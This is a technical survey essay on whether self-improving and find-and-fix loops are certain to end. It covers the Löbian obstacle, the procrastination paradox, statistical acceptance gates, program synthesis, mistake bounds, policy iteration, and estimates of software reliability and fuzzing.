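This allows two rewrites, and an agent that starts with *T*₇, as in Fallenstein and Soares's example, gets seven. The level is a whole number that falls by at least one with each rewrite, so the rewrites must eventually end. A stronger system that trusted every *T*ₙ would let the agent choose any *n* for its first successor, but the level would fall with each rewrite after that.

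A loop that follows this rule is certain to end, even if the last version still has obvious defects. An agent at *T*₀ can repair them only if it can work out the effects of the repair without relying on its successor's proofs. Fallenstein and Soares don't find the rule "particularly satisfactory".

They consider another approach more promising. It uses an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which can prove the next one sound, so the agent can justify any number of rewrites. These proofs cover only claims that a single counterexample could refute, such as "at no time does the AI destroy the world". Many software specifications have this form, such as the claim that a program never gives a wrong answer. Löb's theorem therefore doesn't by itself force a self-improving system to stop.

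### The button that nobody presses

Trusting successors too easily can also be dangerous. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent whose only goal is to press a certain button at some point, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same code.

In the procrastination paradox, an agent's goal is for a button to be pressed at some point. The agent reasons that if it does nothing now, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. Either way the goal is met, so the agent sees no need to press it now. Every later version reasons the same way, and none of them ever presses the button. A self-improving system could make the same mistake if each version left the real work to a better successor.

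An agent that uses ZFC avoids the paradox because it doesn't trust its successor's proofs, so it can't show that waiting is safe and presses the button. The Löbian obstacle is therefore also a safeguard, and any way around it must avoid bringing the paradox back. The ascending theories don't support the agent's argument for waiting, because no finite delay could refute the claim that it will eventually press the button.

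### Probabilities in place of proofs

Perhaps an agent needs only a high probability that its successor is reliable, rather than a proof. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out if the system tolerates tiny errors in its beliefs about itself. But Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox affects this system in almost the same form.

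More recent work is at an early stage. An agent "tiles" if its important properties carry over from each version to the next. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but add that he had no result showing that such agents tile. They sketch some basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

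A successor may also be far more intelligent than the agent that has to approve it. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares use the title phrase, which refers to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, for the problem of reasoning reliably about such a successor. The agent can't predict its successor's every move, because it would then already be as capable as the successor, so it has to reason in more general terms. Similarly, a chess player can expect a strong program to win without knowing which moves it will make.

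In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and keeps revising them. The probabilities work like prices in a market where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The method sets prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. As a result, the probability of every statement converges, to 1 if the statement is provable and to 0 if it is refutable. The method also treats its own later probabilities as roughly reliable. Given the information that a statement will later have a probability of at least 90%, it assigns the statement at least about 90% now.

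The probabilities converge, but no program can always calculate how long to wait until one is close to its limit. This is for much the same reason that trial and error can't always show which answer is final. If such a program existed, it could be used to tell every provable statement from every refutable one, which a classical theorem rules out, at least for formal systems that include arithmetic.

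A logical inductor could therefore settle on the right belief about whether a program has defects, but nobody could calculate in general when it had done so. If the program had no defects but the inductor's axioms couldn't prove this, the probability it assigned to the program being free of defects would settle below 1.

### Tests in place of proofs

In practice, self-improving systems no longer use proofs to decide which changes to keep. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) finds that developers have replaced the Gödel machine's guarantees with statistical approximations. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, relies on test scores.

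Wu and colleagues try to keep part of the guarantee. The user sets a limit δ, say 5%, on the probability that the system ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement. Each attempt uses up part of this limit. One option is to allow attempt *k* an error probability of δ/(*k*(*k* + 1)). With δ at 5%, that is 2.5% for the first attempt, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. The total never exceeds 5%, however many attempts there are.

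One of their tests works like a series of bets. The gate starts with a capital of 1 and bets part of it, at even odds, that the new version will beat the old one on a fresh example. If the new version is no better, the capital doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1/40, or 2.5%. The gate accepts the first candidate if the capital reaches 40, which takes ten wins in a row if it always bets half its capital. For the tenth candidate, the capital has to reach 2,200, which takes 19 wins in a row.

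In a short demonstration with an image classifier, which used a different test, the gate accepted one change and rejected the next. In 25,000 random draws from a pool of test images, the first candidate was right and the old version wrong 3,941 times, and the reverse happened 954 times. For the second candidate, which had looked slightly better during development, the counts were 401 and 405.

In a larger experiment on settings for numerical integration, a quick check on eight examples accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 simulated runs. Wu and colleagues' gate accepted none, and its final success rate was about two percentage points higher, but it needed almost nine times as many evaluations. Testing each change at a constant 5% level, without an overall budget, also accepted none and needed fewer evaluations than the gate. The experiment therefore supports careful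 testing but doesn't show that the budget helps.

Even a valid statistical test guarantees much less than a Gödel machine's proof. The test compares the new version with the old one on a single score and does not measure how the change affects later improvements. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues) reports a mismatch between coding agents' benchmark scores and their potential for further self-improvement. A system that always keeps the higher-scoring version may therefore choose a worse starting point for the next round.

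An average score is also a poor measure of rare failures. If a change introduces a defect that affects one input in a million, 25,000 random examples have only about a 2.5% chance of including such an input. The change could raise the average score and pass even if the defect is disastrous.

A Gödel machine may rewrite all its software, including its proof searcher, but Wu and colleagues don't allow their statistical version to rewrite the evaluator, the test or the record of the error budget. Somebody else has to justify any change to those parts.

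### An error budget that runs out

A fixed error budget makes each new improvement harder to accept. Wu and colleagues calculated the effect for a modest but real improvement, in which the new version wins 55% of comparisons with the old one, and a limit of 512 comparisons per attempt. Their test accepts such a change 23.6% of the time on the first attempt, 4.6% on the tenth and 1.0% on the fortieth. A better test would accept it more often, but no test at that error level could exceed 4.0% on the fortieth attempt.

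They also prove that, under certain conditions, the system will almost surely accept only finitely many changes. The main condition is a fixed limit on how strong the evidence from any one attempt can be. As with the descending chain of theories, the loop reaches a fixed point even if there are always better versions to find. The theorem doesn't establish when this will happen. In the simulated setting, its upper limit on the expected number of accepted changes has 153 digits. The result may also not hold for a system that collects more and more evidence per attempt.

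*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) relaxes the guarantee so that the system can accept more changes. The relaxed guarantee limits the expected *share* of accepted changes that are unacceptably bad, over a number of rounds fixed in advance. Each accepted change makes the next test less strict, because one mistake among ten accepted changes is a smaller share than one among two.

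The method was tested on language-model agents that improve their own prompts, tools and other components. With a gate that accepted any increase in the validation score, about 46% of accepted changes brought no real improvement. With the method, the figure was 2.8%. The largest drop in performance during a run also shrank, from an average of about 5 percentage points to 0.05.

This guarantee depends on assumptions about how much reusing test examples distorts the scores. It also lets the user tolerate small losses, which could add up. If the user tolerates losses of less than one percentage point, twenty accepted changes that each lower the score by 0.9 points would lower it by 18 points in total, and none of them would count as an error.

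## When is a find-and-fix loop certain to end?

The descending chain of theories must end because its level is a whole number that falls with every rewrite and can't go below zero. By the same argument, any loop must end if every step lowers a measure that can't fall forever. Alan Turing used this idea in 1949 to prove that a program halts.

The simplest measure of a find-and-fix loop's progress is the number of defects, which works as long as every round removes at least one and adds none. But a loop can be certain to end even if that number rises for a while. Suppose repairing a serious defect may introduce any number of minor ones, but repairing a minor one never introduces any defects. A program starts with two serious defects, and each round repairs one defect. The first serious repair adds 100 minor defects and the second adds 1,000, so the loop takes 1,102 rounds. It was certain to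 end because the number of serious defects never rises, and whenever that number stays the same, the number of minor ones falls. But nobody could have worked out a limit on the number of rounds in advance. If repairing a minor defect could introduce a serious one, the loop might never end.

### Ruling out candidates

Counterexample-guided synthesis is a find-and-fix loop for writing programs. A proposer picks a program from a set of candidates, and a verifier looks for a counterexample, which is an input on which the program violates the specification. If the verifier finds one, the proposer picks a candidate that handles all the counterexamples so far, and the loop repeats.

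Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, explain that a find-and-fix loop ends with a correct program if there are finitely many candidate programs and each counterexample rules out at least one more. With 1,000 candidates, one of them correct, the loop needs at most 999 counterexamples.

If the set of candidate programs is infinite, the loop may never end. Suppose the program should accept every whole number from 0 upwards. The candidates are "accept everything" and "accept numbers up to *k*" for each *k*, and the proposer picks the lowest limit that fits the counterexamples so far. It starts with "up to 0", and the verifier returns 1, which this program wrongly rejects. The proposer then tries "up to 1", "up to 2", and so on. It never reaches "accept everything", even though that program is in the set and the verifier makes no mistakes, because some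 limit always fits the counterexamples found so far.

*Abstract Learning Frameworks for Synthesis* (Löding, Madhusudan and Neider, 2015) gives two conditions that the verifier must meet. "Progress" means that whenever the program is wrong, the verifier returns a counterexample that rules it out. "Honesty" means that no counterexample rules out a correct program. Under these conditions the loop converges "in the limit", but reaching the limit may take infinitely many rounds, as it does here.

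One way to make the loop end is to try simpler programs first, in an order that puts only finitely many programs before any given one. If "accept everything" is fifth in the order, the proposer reaches it after at most four wrong programs. The original proposer failed because it put infinitely many programs before the correct one. Even with a suitable order, the loop can take impractically long, as Hutter's algorithm can, because each extra bit in the correct program's length roughly doubles the number of shorter strings to try.

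Löding and colleagues also propose a less obvious method, in which well-chosen early proposals can ensure that the loop ends even with infinitely many candidates. Suppose the learner is looking for an unknown, non-empty interval of whole numbers. It first proposes the empty interval, so the verifier has to reveal a number inside the right one, say 11. From then on, the learner proposes the largest interval that contains 11 and none of the numbers it knows to be outside, so every counterexample is a number outside the right interval. The first counterexample above 11, say 100, leaves only finitely many possible upper ends, and each later one above 11 is closer to 11. The same happens below 11, so the loop must end.

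### When the verifier falls short

If a verifier misses a defect, the loop may stop at an incorrect program. If it raises a false alarm, as AI reviewers sometimes do, it may rule out the only correct program. The loop then runs out of candidates or, if there are infinitely many, may never end.

Jha and Seshia show how a limited verifier can leave a loop stuck on a wrong program. Suppose the program should accept only numbers above 200, but the verifier can't find counterexamples of 100 or more. A program that accepts all numbers above 150 is wrong about 151 to 200, and the verifier will never find those errors, however many rounds the loop runs.

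A verifier that always returns the smallest counterexample doesn't let the loop learn anything that it couldn't learn with one that returns any counterexample. But a weaker verifier can help if the learner has limited memory. Some problems are then solvable with a verifier that returns only counterexamples smaller than the largest correct example so far, but not with one that may return any counterexample. This is probably because the weaker verifier keeps track of past examples, so its answers give the learner information about those it couldn't store. With unlimited memory, the advantage disappears.

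Even with a finite set of candidates, counterexamples may be an inefficient way to find the right program. Suppose the right program outputs 0 on all 1,000 inputs, and each of the 1,000 wrong candidates outputs 1 on just one input, a different one for each candidate. Testing one input rules out only one wrong candidate, so it takes 1,000 tests to establish that the right program is correct. A verifier that can prove programs correct could confirm the right one as soon as somebody proposed it.

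### Learning an unknown machine

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, searches an infinite set of candidates but needs only a limited number of rounds. It learns a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string of symbols, moves between a fixed number of states and accepts or rejects the string. The algorithm can query whether the unknown automaton accepts a particular string. It can also propose a complete automaton, and it then receives either confirmation that the two are equivalent or a counterexample.

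Suppose the unknown machine accepts strings of 0s and 1s in which the number of 1s is divisible by three. It needs three states, one for each possible remainder. After checking whether the unknown machine accepts a few short strings, L* proposes a two-state machine that accepts only strings without any 1s. The counterexample 111, which the proposed machine wrongly rejects, shows that the correct machine must distinguish strings with one 1 from strings with two. L* adds a third state, and its next proposal is correct.

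Each counterexample makes L* add at least one state to its proposed automaton, which never has more states than the smallest automaton equivalent to the unknown machine. If that smallest automaton has *n* states, L* needs at most *n* equivalence questions, including the one that confirms the answer. L* works without being given *n* in advance.

This method works because the unknown machine has finitely many states and somebody can answer the equivalence questions correctly. Engineers applying it to real software usually have to replace those questions with tests. The number of counterexamples is still limited, but passing all the tests no longer proves that the learner has finished.

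### A limit on mistakes

Majority voting can rule out candidate rules much faster than trying them one at a time. Suppose a learner has 1,000,000 candidate rules, one of which is correct. For each input in a series, it predicts the "yes" or "no" answer that most of the remaining rules give, finds out the right answer, and drops every rule that was wrong.

Each mistake the learner makes rules out at least half of the remaining candidate rules. One mistake leaves at most 500,000, ten leave at most 976, and 19 leave only the correct one. The learner therefore makes at most 19 mistakes, whereas trying one rule at a time could take 999,999 counterexamples.

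This limits the number of mistakes but not the time between them. If the input that would expose the last mistake is rare, the learner could give a million correct answers before making it.

The limit also assumes that the feedback is always right, because a single false alarm could eliminate the correct rule. A more robust method by Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth halves a candidate's voting weight after each error instead of dropping the candidate. If the best of 1,000,000 candidates differs from the feedback ten times, the method differs from the feedback at most 72 times. But if even the best candidate keeps differing from the feedback, the method may keep making mistakes indefinitely.

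In 1988, Littlestone found the exact condition under which a learner can guarantee a limit on its mistakes. The condition depends on trees of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question and every path fits at least one candidate. An opponent could follow such a tree and declare each of the learner's predictions wrong without ever contradicting all the candidates. The Littlestone dimension of a set of candidates is the depth of the deepest complete tree of this kind. If it is a finite number *d*, some learner makes at most *d* mistakes, and no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer. If there are trees of every depth, no learner can guarantee any limit.

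An infinite set of possible rules can have a small Littlestone dimension. If exactly one whole number is "special", and it could be any of them, a learner can answer "no" until it is wrong once. It then knows the special number, so the dimension is 1. The dimension is infinite if the rule is an unknown cut-off between 0 and 1. The opponent can ask about 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75, and so on, and can call every answer wrong because a range of possible cut-offs always remains.

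### When evaluation is slightly wrong

Policy iteration, which Ronald Howard published in 1960, is a loop that can end at the best possible policy and detect that no better one exists. A policy specifies which action an agent takes in each state of its environment. The loop first calculates the current policy's expected total reward from each state, discounting rewards by a factor of γ for each step into the future. It then switches to the best action in each state according to those values, and repeats.

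In policy iteration with exact evaluation, each new policy is at least as good as the old one from every state and better from at least one, unless the old policy was already optimal. The loop therefore never returns to an earlier policy, and it must end because the number of policies is finite. With ten states and four actions in each, for example, there are 4¹⁰ policies, or about a million. If changing the action in any single state doesn't help, no policy is better, so there is also a reliable test for when the loop has finished. In most self-improving systems, nobody knows whether a version that small changes can't improve could still be improved by a large one.

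Now suppose the calculated values can be wrong by up to ε. The best-known guarantee is that the gap between the policy's value and the optimum will eventually be at most about

2γε/(1 − γ)²

If γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and the reward per step is between 0 and 1, the total reward is at most 10 and the formula gives 1.8. An evaluation error of 0.1% of the maximum total can therefore leave a gap of 18% of that maximum.

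In each round, the improvement step closes at least a tenth of the gap, but evaluation errors can widen it by up to 2γε/(1 − γ) = 0.18. At a gap of 5, the loop gains at least 0.5 and loses at most 0.18, so it makes progress. At a gap of 1.8, a tenth is 0.18, and the two effects can cancel out. If γ is 0.99 and ε is unchanged, they can cancel out at a gap of 198, which is beyond the scale's maximum of 100, so progress is not guaranteed at any gap.

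The loop may also switch between two policies forever, because errors in evaluating policy A can make B look better, and errors in evaluating B can make A look better. A gate can prevent this. If it measures each policy's overall score to within 0.01 and accepts only measured gains of more than 0.02, every accepted change is a real improvement. No policy can then return, so the loop must end, but it may end before it reaches the optimum.

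### A fixed chance of success per round

Language models now write programs in loops with formal verifiers. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) models such a loop as four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding loop invariants (facts that stay true on every pass through a program's loop), and having a solver prove the program correct. The model assumes that every attempt at a stage succeeds with the same probability δ, and that the system retries a stage after a failure. Under these assumptions, the process ends with probability 1 for any δ above zero. Each stage takes 1/δ attempts on average, so all four take 4/δ, which is 8 attempts for δ = 0.5 and 40 for δ = 0.1.

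Dantas and colleagues report that all 90,000 of their trials succeeded and that the results closely matched the formula. In these trials, a computer drew random numbers from the distribution that the theorem assumes, without using a language model or a verifier. All the trials together took about a tenth of a second. The match confirms the formula for the average but is not evidence about real systems, which the paper leaves to future work.

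The simulation also contradicts the theorem's limit on the probability of long runs. For δ = 0.1, the probability of needing more than 97 attempts should be at most about 0.15% under this limit. In the simulation, 97 was the 99th percentile, and the correct probability is about 1%.

The assumption that a failed stage can simply be retried is also questionable. If the code is wrong, retrying the last stage will never prove it correct, so the system has to go back and change the code. In the extreme case where every failure sends it back to the first stage, the average number of attempts rises from 8 to 30 for δ = 0.5, and from 40 to 11,110 for δ = 0.1.

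Most importantly, δ may fall from one attempt to the next. Whether a single stage is certain to succeed then depends on how fast it falls:

| Chance of success at each attempt | Chance of eventual success | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, … | 100% | 2 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 100% | Infinite |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | About 71% | No finite average, since some runs never succeed |

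If the chance of success, δ, halved after every attempt at each of the four stages, only about 26% of runs would ever finish, even though δ would never reach zero.

Adnan and Kuhn (2025) provide some evidence of such a decline in *The Debugging Decay Index*. They gave 18 language models a set of short programming problems, let them debug their failed programs repeatedly, and measured the share of the remaining problems that each model solved at each attempt. Most models lost 60–80% of their debugging effectiveness within two or three attempts, and an exponential curve fitted the results of 13 models very well. For Devstral, a coding model, the fitted curve falls by almost half with each attempt, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo by about three quarters.

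However, part of this decline may only reflect which problems are left. *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) reports that GPT-4 was gaining almost nothing by the third attempt, while a small Qwen model still benefited from the fifth. The paper suggests that more capable models solve the manageable problems early, leaving fewer of them for later attempts.

An example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each easy problem at every attempt and a 5% chance of solving each hard one, and there are equally many of both. It solves 42.5% of all problems at the first attempt, 18% of the remaining ones at the second and 8% of those still remaining at the third. The success rate falls even though the chance of solving any particular problem never changes. Every problem is still certain to be solved eventually, but using the initial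 42.5% as a fixed δ would give an expected average of 2.4 attempts per problem, when the true average is 10.6.

Adnan and Kuhn also report that clearing the conversation and starting again at the right time can restore effectiveness. This suggests that models sometimes get stuck on a failed approach, and that harder problems don't fully explain the decay. The decay rates may be a poor guide to current models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, already solved 94% of the problems on the first attempt, which left too little data to fit a curve.

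### When the system changes the conditions

All these guarantees require something to stay fixed, such as the set of candidates or the specification, but a system that improves itself may change it.

If new versions can propose programs that earlier ones couldn't, the number of remaining candidates may rise instead of falling. If the set doubles after each mistake, for example, majority voting may never narrow it down. The bounded search of Moser and colleagues ends within each round, but if every new version brings new proposals, there may be no last round. Trying simpler programs first still works if every new candidate comes after the correct one. But a system that invents a new programming language may change which programs count as simple, and could keep putting new candidates ahead of the correct one.

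A find-and-fix loop is certain to end, even if its detector keeps improving, when the specification and a finite set of candidate programs stay fixed, the detector never raises a false alarm, and the system never returns to a program it has ruled out. Each time the detector finds a defect, it rules out at least one more candidate. With 1,000 candidates, one of them correct, this can happen at most 999 times. But unless the detector can prove a program correct, nobody can tell whether the current version is the last. A self-improving system might also make its detector worse, and then stop at a version with defects that the old detector would have found.

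Changing the specification can undo earlier progress, because a program that was wrong under the old specification may be right under the new one. If the system only adds requirements, programs it has ruled out stay ruled out, so a loop over a finite set of programs still ends, though perhaps with no program left. If it can also drop requirements, the loop may go on forever. Suppose one program is faster and another is shorter, and the system alternates between asking for the fastest program and the shortest. It will keep swapping one for the other, and each swap will be an improvement by the current standard.

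## How many defects remain in tested software, and how fast do they run out?

A find-and-fix loop that starts with finitely many defects and adds none needs only finitely many repairs. But nobody can count the defects left in a large program, so engineers estimate the number by fitting formulas, called reliability growth models, to the rate at which testers have found defects so far.

### Two models that agree for ten weeks

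In 1979, Amrit Goel and Kazuhira Okumoto published a model of a program with a limited number of defects, all equally easy to find. If *a* is the expected total and *b* is the rate at which testing uncovers each defect, the expected number of finds by time *t* is

*a*(1 − e^(−*bt*))

John Musa and Okumoto later proposed a model without a ceiling, in which each find lowers the rate of further finds by the same percentage. The expected number is then

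(1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θ*t*)

where λ₀ is the initial rate of finds and θ determines how quickly that rate falls.

Suppose *a* = 100 and *b* = 0.1 per week in the Goel–Okumoto model, and λ₀ = 10 per week and θ = 0.0137 in the Musa–Okumoto model. The expected finds are:

| Week | Goel–Okumoto | Musa–Okumoto |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 5 | 39 | 38 |
| 10 | 63 | 63 |
| 20 | 86 | 96 |
| 50 | 99 | 150 |
| 100 | 100 | 196 |

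In the first ten weeks, the two curves never differ by more than about 1.3 defects. Chance alone would typically move the count at week 10 by about 8 in either direction, so the data can't show which model is right. Yet under Goel–Okumoto about 37 defects remain at that point, while under Musa–Okumoto the number of defects testers can still find has no limit.

Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, compared nine models on software releases at Tandem Computers and found that a simple exponential curve like Goel and Okumoto's did best. This supports a ceiling on the total number of defects only over the period that Tandem's data covered. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that no model is accurate in all circumstances and that engineers cannot pick the best one in advance. Engineers can instead compare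 each model's earlier predictions with what happened next to learn which to trust for a particular program.

### Why the last defects are the rarest

Some defects are harder to find than others. Suppose a program has three defects. On average, the first causes a failure every 10 hours of use, the second every 1,000 hours and the third every 100,000 hours. A defect with failure rate λ escapes *t* hours of testing with probability e^(−λ*t*). After 1,000 hours, testing has almost certainly exposed the first defect, but the second has a 37% chance of remaining undetected and the third has a 99% chance. Testing removes the defects that cause frequent failures first, so most of those that remain cause failures only rarely.

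In 1984, Edward Adams reported this pattern in the service history of IBM's mainframe operating systems. Most of the benefit of fixing defects came from fixing the small number that caused frequent problems and turned up early. Littlewood and Strigini cite data, apparently Adams's, on some large systems in which about a third of the defects each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. Measuring such a low rate takes many machines, but 5,000 of them accumulate 5,000 years of running time in one year.

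Brady, Anderson and Ball's *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* explains why large systems improve so slowly under these conditions. Each defect's chance of surviving falls exponentially with total testing time *t*, but the whole system's failure rate falls only as *k*/*t*, where *k* is a constant. The average time between failures is therefore *t*/*k*, so doubling it requires doubling the total testing time.

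This happens when the defects' failure rates span many orders of magnitude. Suppose 23 defects each cause a failure once every 1 to 10 hours, another 23 once every 10 to 100 hours, and so on up to once every 100 million hours. That makes 184 defects, and at first the program fails about ten times an hour. After 10,000 hours of testing and repair, it fails about once every 1,000 hours. Its failure rate has fallen by a factor of 10,000, but almost half the defects remain. Each further tenfold increase in testing time uncovers about 23 more.

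For most of that time, the total number of defects found follows a curve like Musa and Okumoto's, even though the program started with exactly 184 defects. So a curve that keeps rising is not evidence that the supply of defects is unlimited. Even if Mozilla is right that Firefox has a finite number of defects, testers could keep finding them for longer than anyone will use the browser.

Brady and colleagues' argument depends on a wide spread in how easy defects are to find, although they present it as very general. If all defects were equally easy to find, the failure rate would fall exponentially, as in the Goel–Okumoto model. Adams's measurements do show a wide spread. The number of defects at each failure rate matches the theory well for defects that rarely cause failures. For those that cause failures more often, the number falls more steeply than the theory predicts as the failure rate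 rises.

Progress can also be slower than the theory suggests. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054.

### A worst case for the failure rate

It is possible to limit a program's failure rate without knowing anything about its individual defects except how many there are. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, start from the expected contribution of one defect after *t* hours. This is its failure rate multiplied by the probability that it is still there, or λe^(−λ*t*). A defect with a high rate has probably gone by then, and one with a very low rate hardly matters. The contribution is largest when λ = 1/*t*,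 and it then equals 1/(e*t*), where e is about 2.718. For a program that starts with *N* defects,

expected failure rate after time *t* ≤ *N*/(e*t*)

If a program has 100 defects at release, then after 10,000 hours of use and repair it should fail, on average, at most about once every 272 hours. After 100,000 hours, the limit is once every 2,718 hours. The formula doesn't show when or whether anyone will find a given defect.

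Bishop and Bloomfield assume that the pattern of use stays the same, that engineers correctly repair each defect as soon as it causes a failure, and that a repair doesn't affect the other defects. They argue that breaches of these assumptions matter less over a long period. For example, if each defect has to cause *d* failures before engineers can identify it, the limit rises to *N d*/(e*t*) but still falls over time.

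A faulty repair or an upgrade may add a defect, and the time available to find that defect starts only when it appears. A defect introduced 100 hours ago can contribute up to 100 times as much to the failure rate as one that has been there for 10,000 hours. Frequent changes could therefore keep the failure rate high in a system that repeatedly produces new versions of itself, even if testers have found almost all the defects in the older code.

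The theory fits several sets of data fairly well. In one experiment, three versions of a program contained 31 distinct defects between them, and most of the times to failure were longer than the theory's minimum average. The only one far below that minimum came from a faulty repair. In Tropico-R, a Brazilian telephone exchange system, the average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the minimum. The average fell again after years of use, apparently because newly installed exchanges ran the software with different settings.

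These comparisons are weaker than real forecasts because they used information that nobody has at release. For the experiment, Bishop and Bloomfield set *N* to the number of defects that testers eventually found, and for the industrial systems they mostly assumed one and a half times the known number. The worst case also requires all the defects to have the same failure rate. If the rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the limit is about four times too high. Their later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, obtains a less pessimistic limit by assuming a wide, log-normal spread of rates.

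### What testing cannot show

Some systems need to be far more reliable than any of these examples. According to Littlewood and Strigini, a common requirement for critical aircraft systems is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

Suppose a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and its testers had no prior idea of its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that it will survive a further *t* hours with probability

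*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

Software that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of surviving another 9,000. An even chance of surviving a billion hours would require a billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 114,000 years. Prior knowledge helps only if it is very strong. In one example, testers who want an even chance of a million hours after testing for only 1,000 must believe before they start that the chance is already almost even.

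Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculate that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission would run for over a million years of testing, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

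They also considered whether a growth model could shorten the testing by extrapolating from the first defects found. In one small program, the failure probability measured over six repairs fell from 98% per input to 0.08%. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 defects to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to find at ten inputs per second. Across the six programs in the experiment, the time to find the last defect ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

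The limit is less severe for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. A system that handles one input a day, with each input taking a tenth of a second to test, would need about 1.3 years of testing for the same requirement. At one input a month, it would need 16 days. Butler and Finelli point out that few real-time systems are like this, and that testers also need time to check whether each answer is right.

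Very reliable software can still exist. Telephone switches in the American Bell system reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers could confirm such reliability only after many copies had been in use for a long time.

The survival formula also leaves out the possibility that a program has no defects. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* addresses this case, in which the program can have a high probability of surviving any further period. If there is a 99% chance that it has no defects, there is at least a 99% chance that it will never fail. But the 99% is difficult to justify. If all we know about a development method is that it has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Even after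 20 perfect versions, the next would have about a 1 in 22 chance of having a defect. This calculation treats the versions as independent and equally likely to succeed, which is probably too generous for a system that changes how it develops its successors.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* says that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical systems, recommends statistical testing but recognises that such testing can't easily demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

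### Fuzzing as a search for new species

A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and checks for crashes and other errors. Marcel Böhme noticed that this resembles an ecologist recording the species in a forest. *STADS* (2018) applies ecologists' statistics to software testing, with each distinct behaviour of the program, such as running a particular part of its code, counted as a "species".

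The central tool is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes, according to I. J. Good, who also predicted the intelligence explosion. It estimates the chance that the next input will show a new behaviour:

*f*₁/*n*

Here *n* is the number of inputs tried so far and *f*₁ is the number of behaviours that have appeared exactly once. If a fuzzer has tried 1,000,000 inputs and seen 20 behaviours exactly once, the estimate is 20/1,000,000, or 0.00002.

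To see why this works, suppose each input shows one behaviour and we shuffle the million inputs. The last input shows something new only if its behaviour appears nowhere else in the record, which is true of 20 of the million inputs. The estimate doesn't require knowing how many behaviours there are or how common each one is.

Even if each input has only a 0.00002 probability of revealing something new, a fuzzer that tries 1,000 inputs per second would see something new about every 50 seconds.

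If the fuzzer hasn't found any errors, an error would be a new behaviour. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore treats the estimate as an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes an error. *STADS* describes it as a limit on the chance that an error in the fuzzer's search space "remains undiscovered". That is too strong if it means the chance that such an error exists. A defect that affects one input in a billion has a 99.9% chance of escaping a million random inputs, however low the estimate is.

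Ecologists also estimate how many species they have missed. A common formula by Anne Chao gives a minimum of about *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and *f*₂ the number seen exactly twice. If the fuzzer has seen 20 behaviours once and 10 twice, it has probably missed at least 20 others. Most of these may be harmless, because the formula counts behaviours rather than defects.

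More computing power helps little in finding the remaining defects. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They found that with exponentially more machines, a fuzzer can cover the same code exponentially faster but reaches new code only linearly faster. For example, if 10 machines find 5 extra vulnerabilities in a day, 100 might find 10 and 1,000 might find 15.

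*Fuzzing*, as quoted in a reader's notes, compares finding vulnerabilities to collecting baseball cards, where the first few are easy to get and each new one is harder. If all the cards are equally common, the comparison understates the problem. With 99 of 100 cards collected, getting the last one takes 100 purchases on average, but the last vulnerability in a program may be millions of times rarer than the first.

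### Each estimate applies to one detector

All these estimates depend on how often the detector in use would trigger each defect. Suppose a program crashes only when its input starts with one specific eight-byte sequence. A fuzzer that picks bytes at random would need about 585,000 years to trigger the crash at a million inputs per second, so the defect would have practically no effect on the Good–Turing estimate. A tool that reads the source code could spot the check for that sequence immediately.

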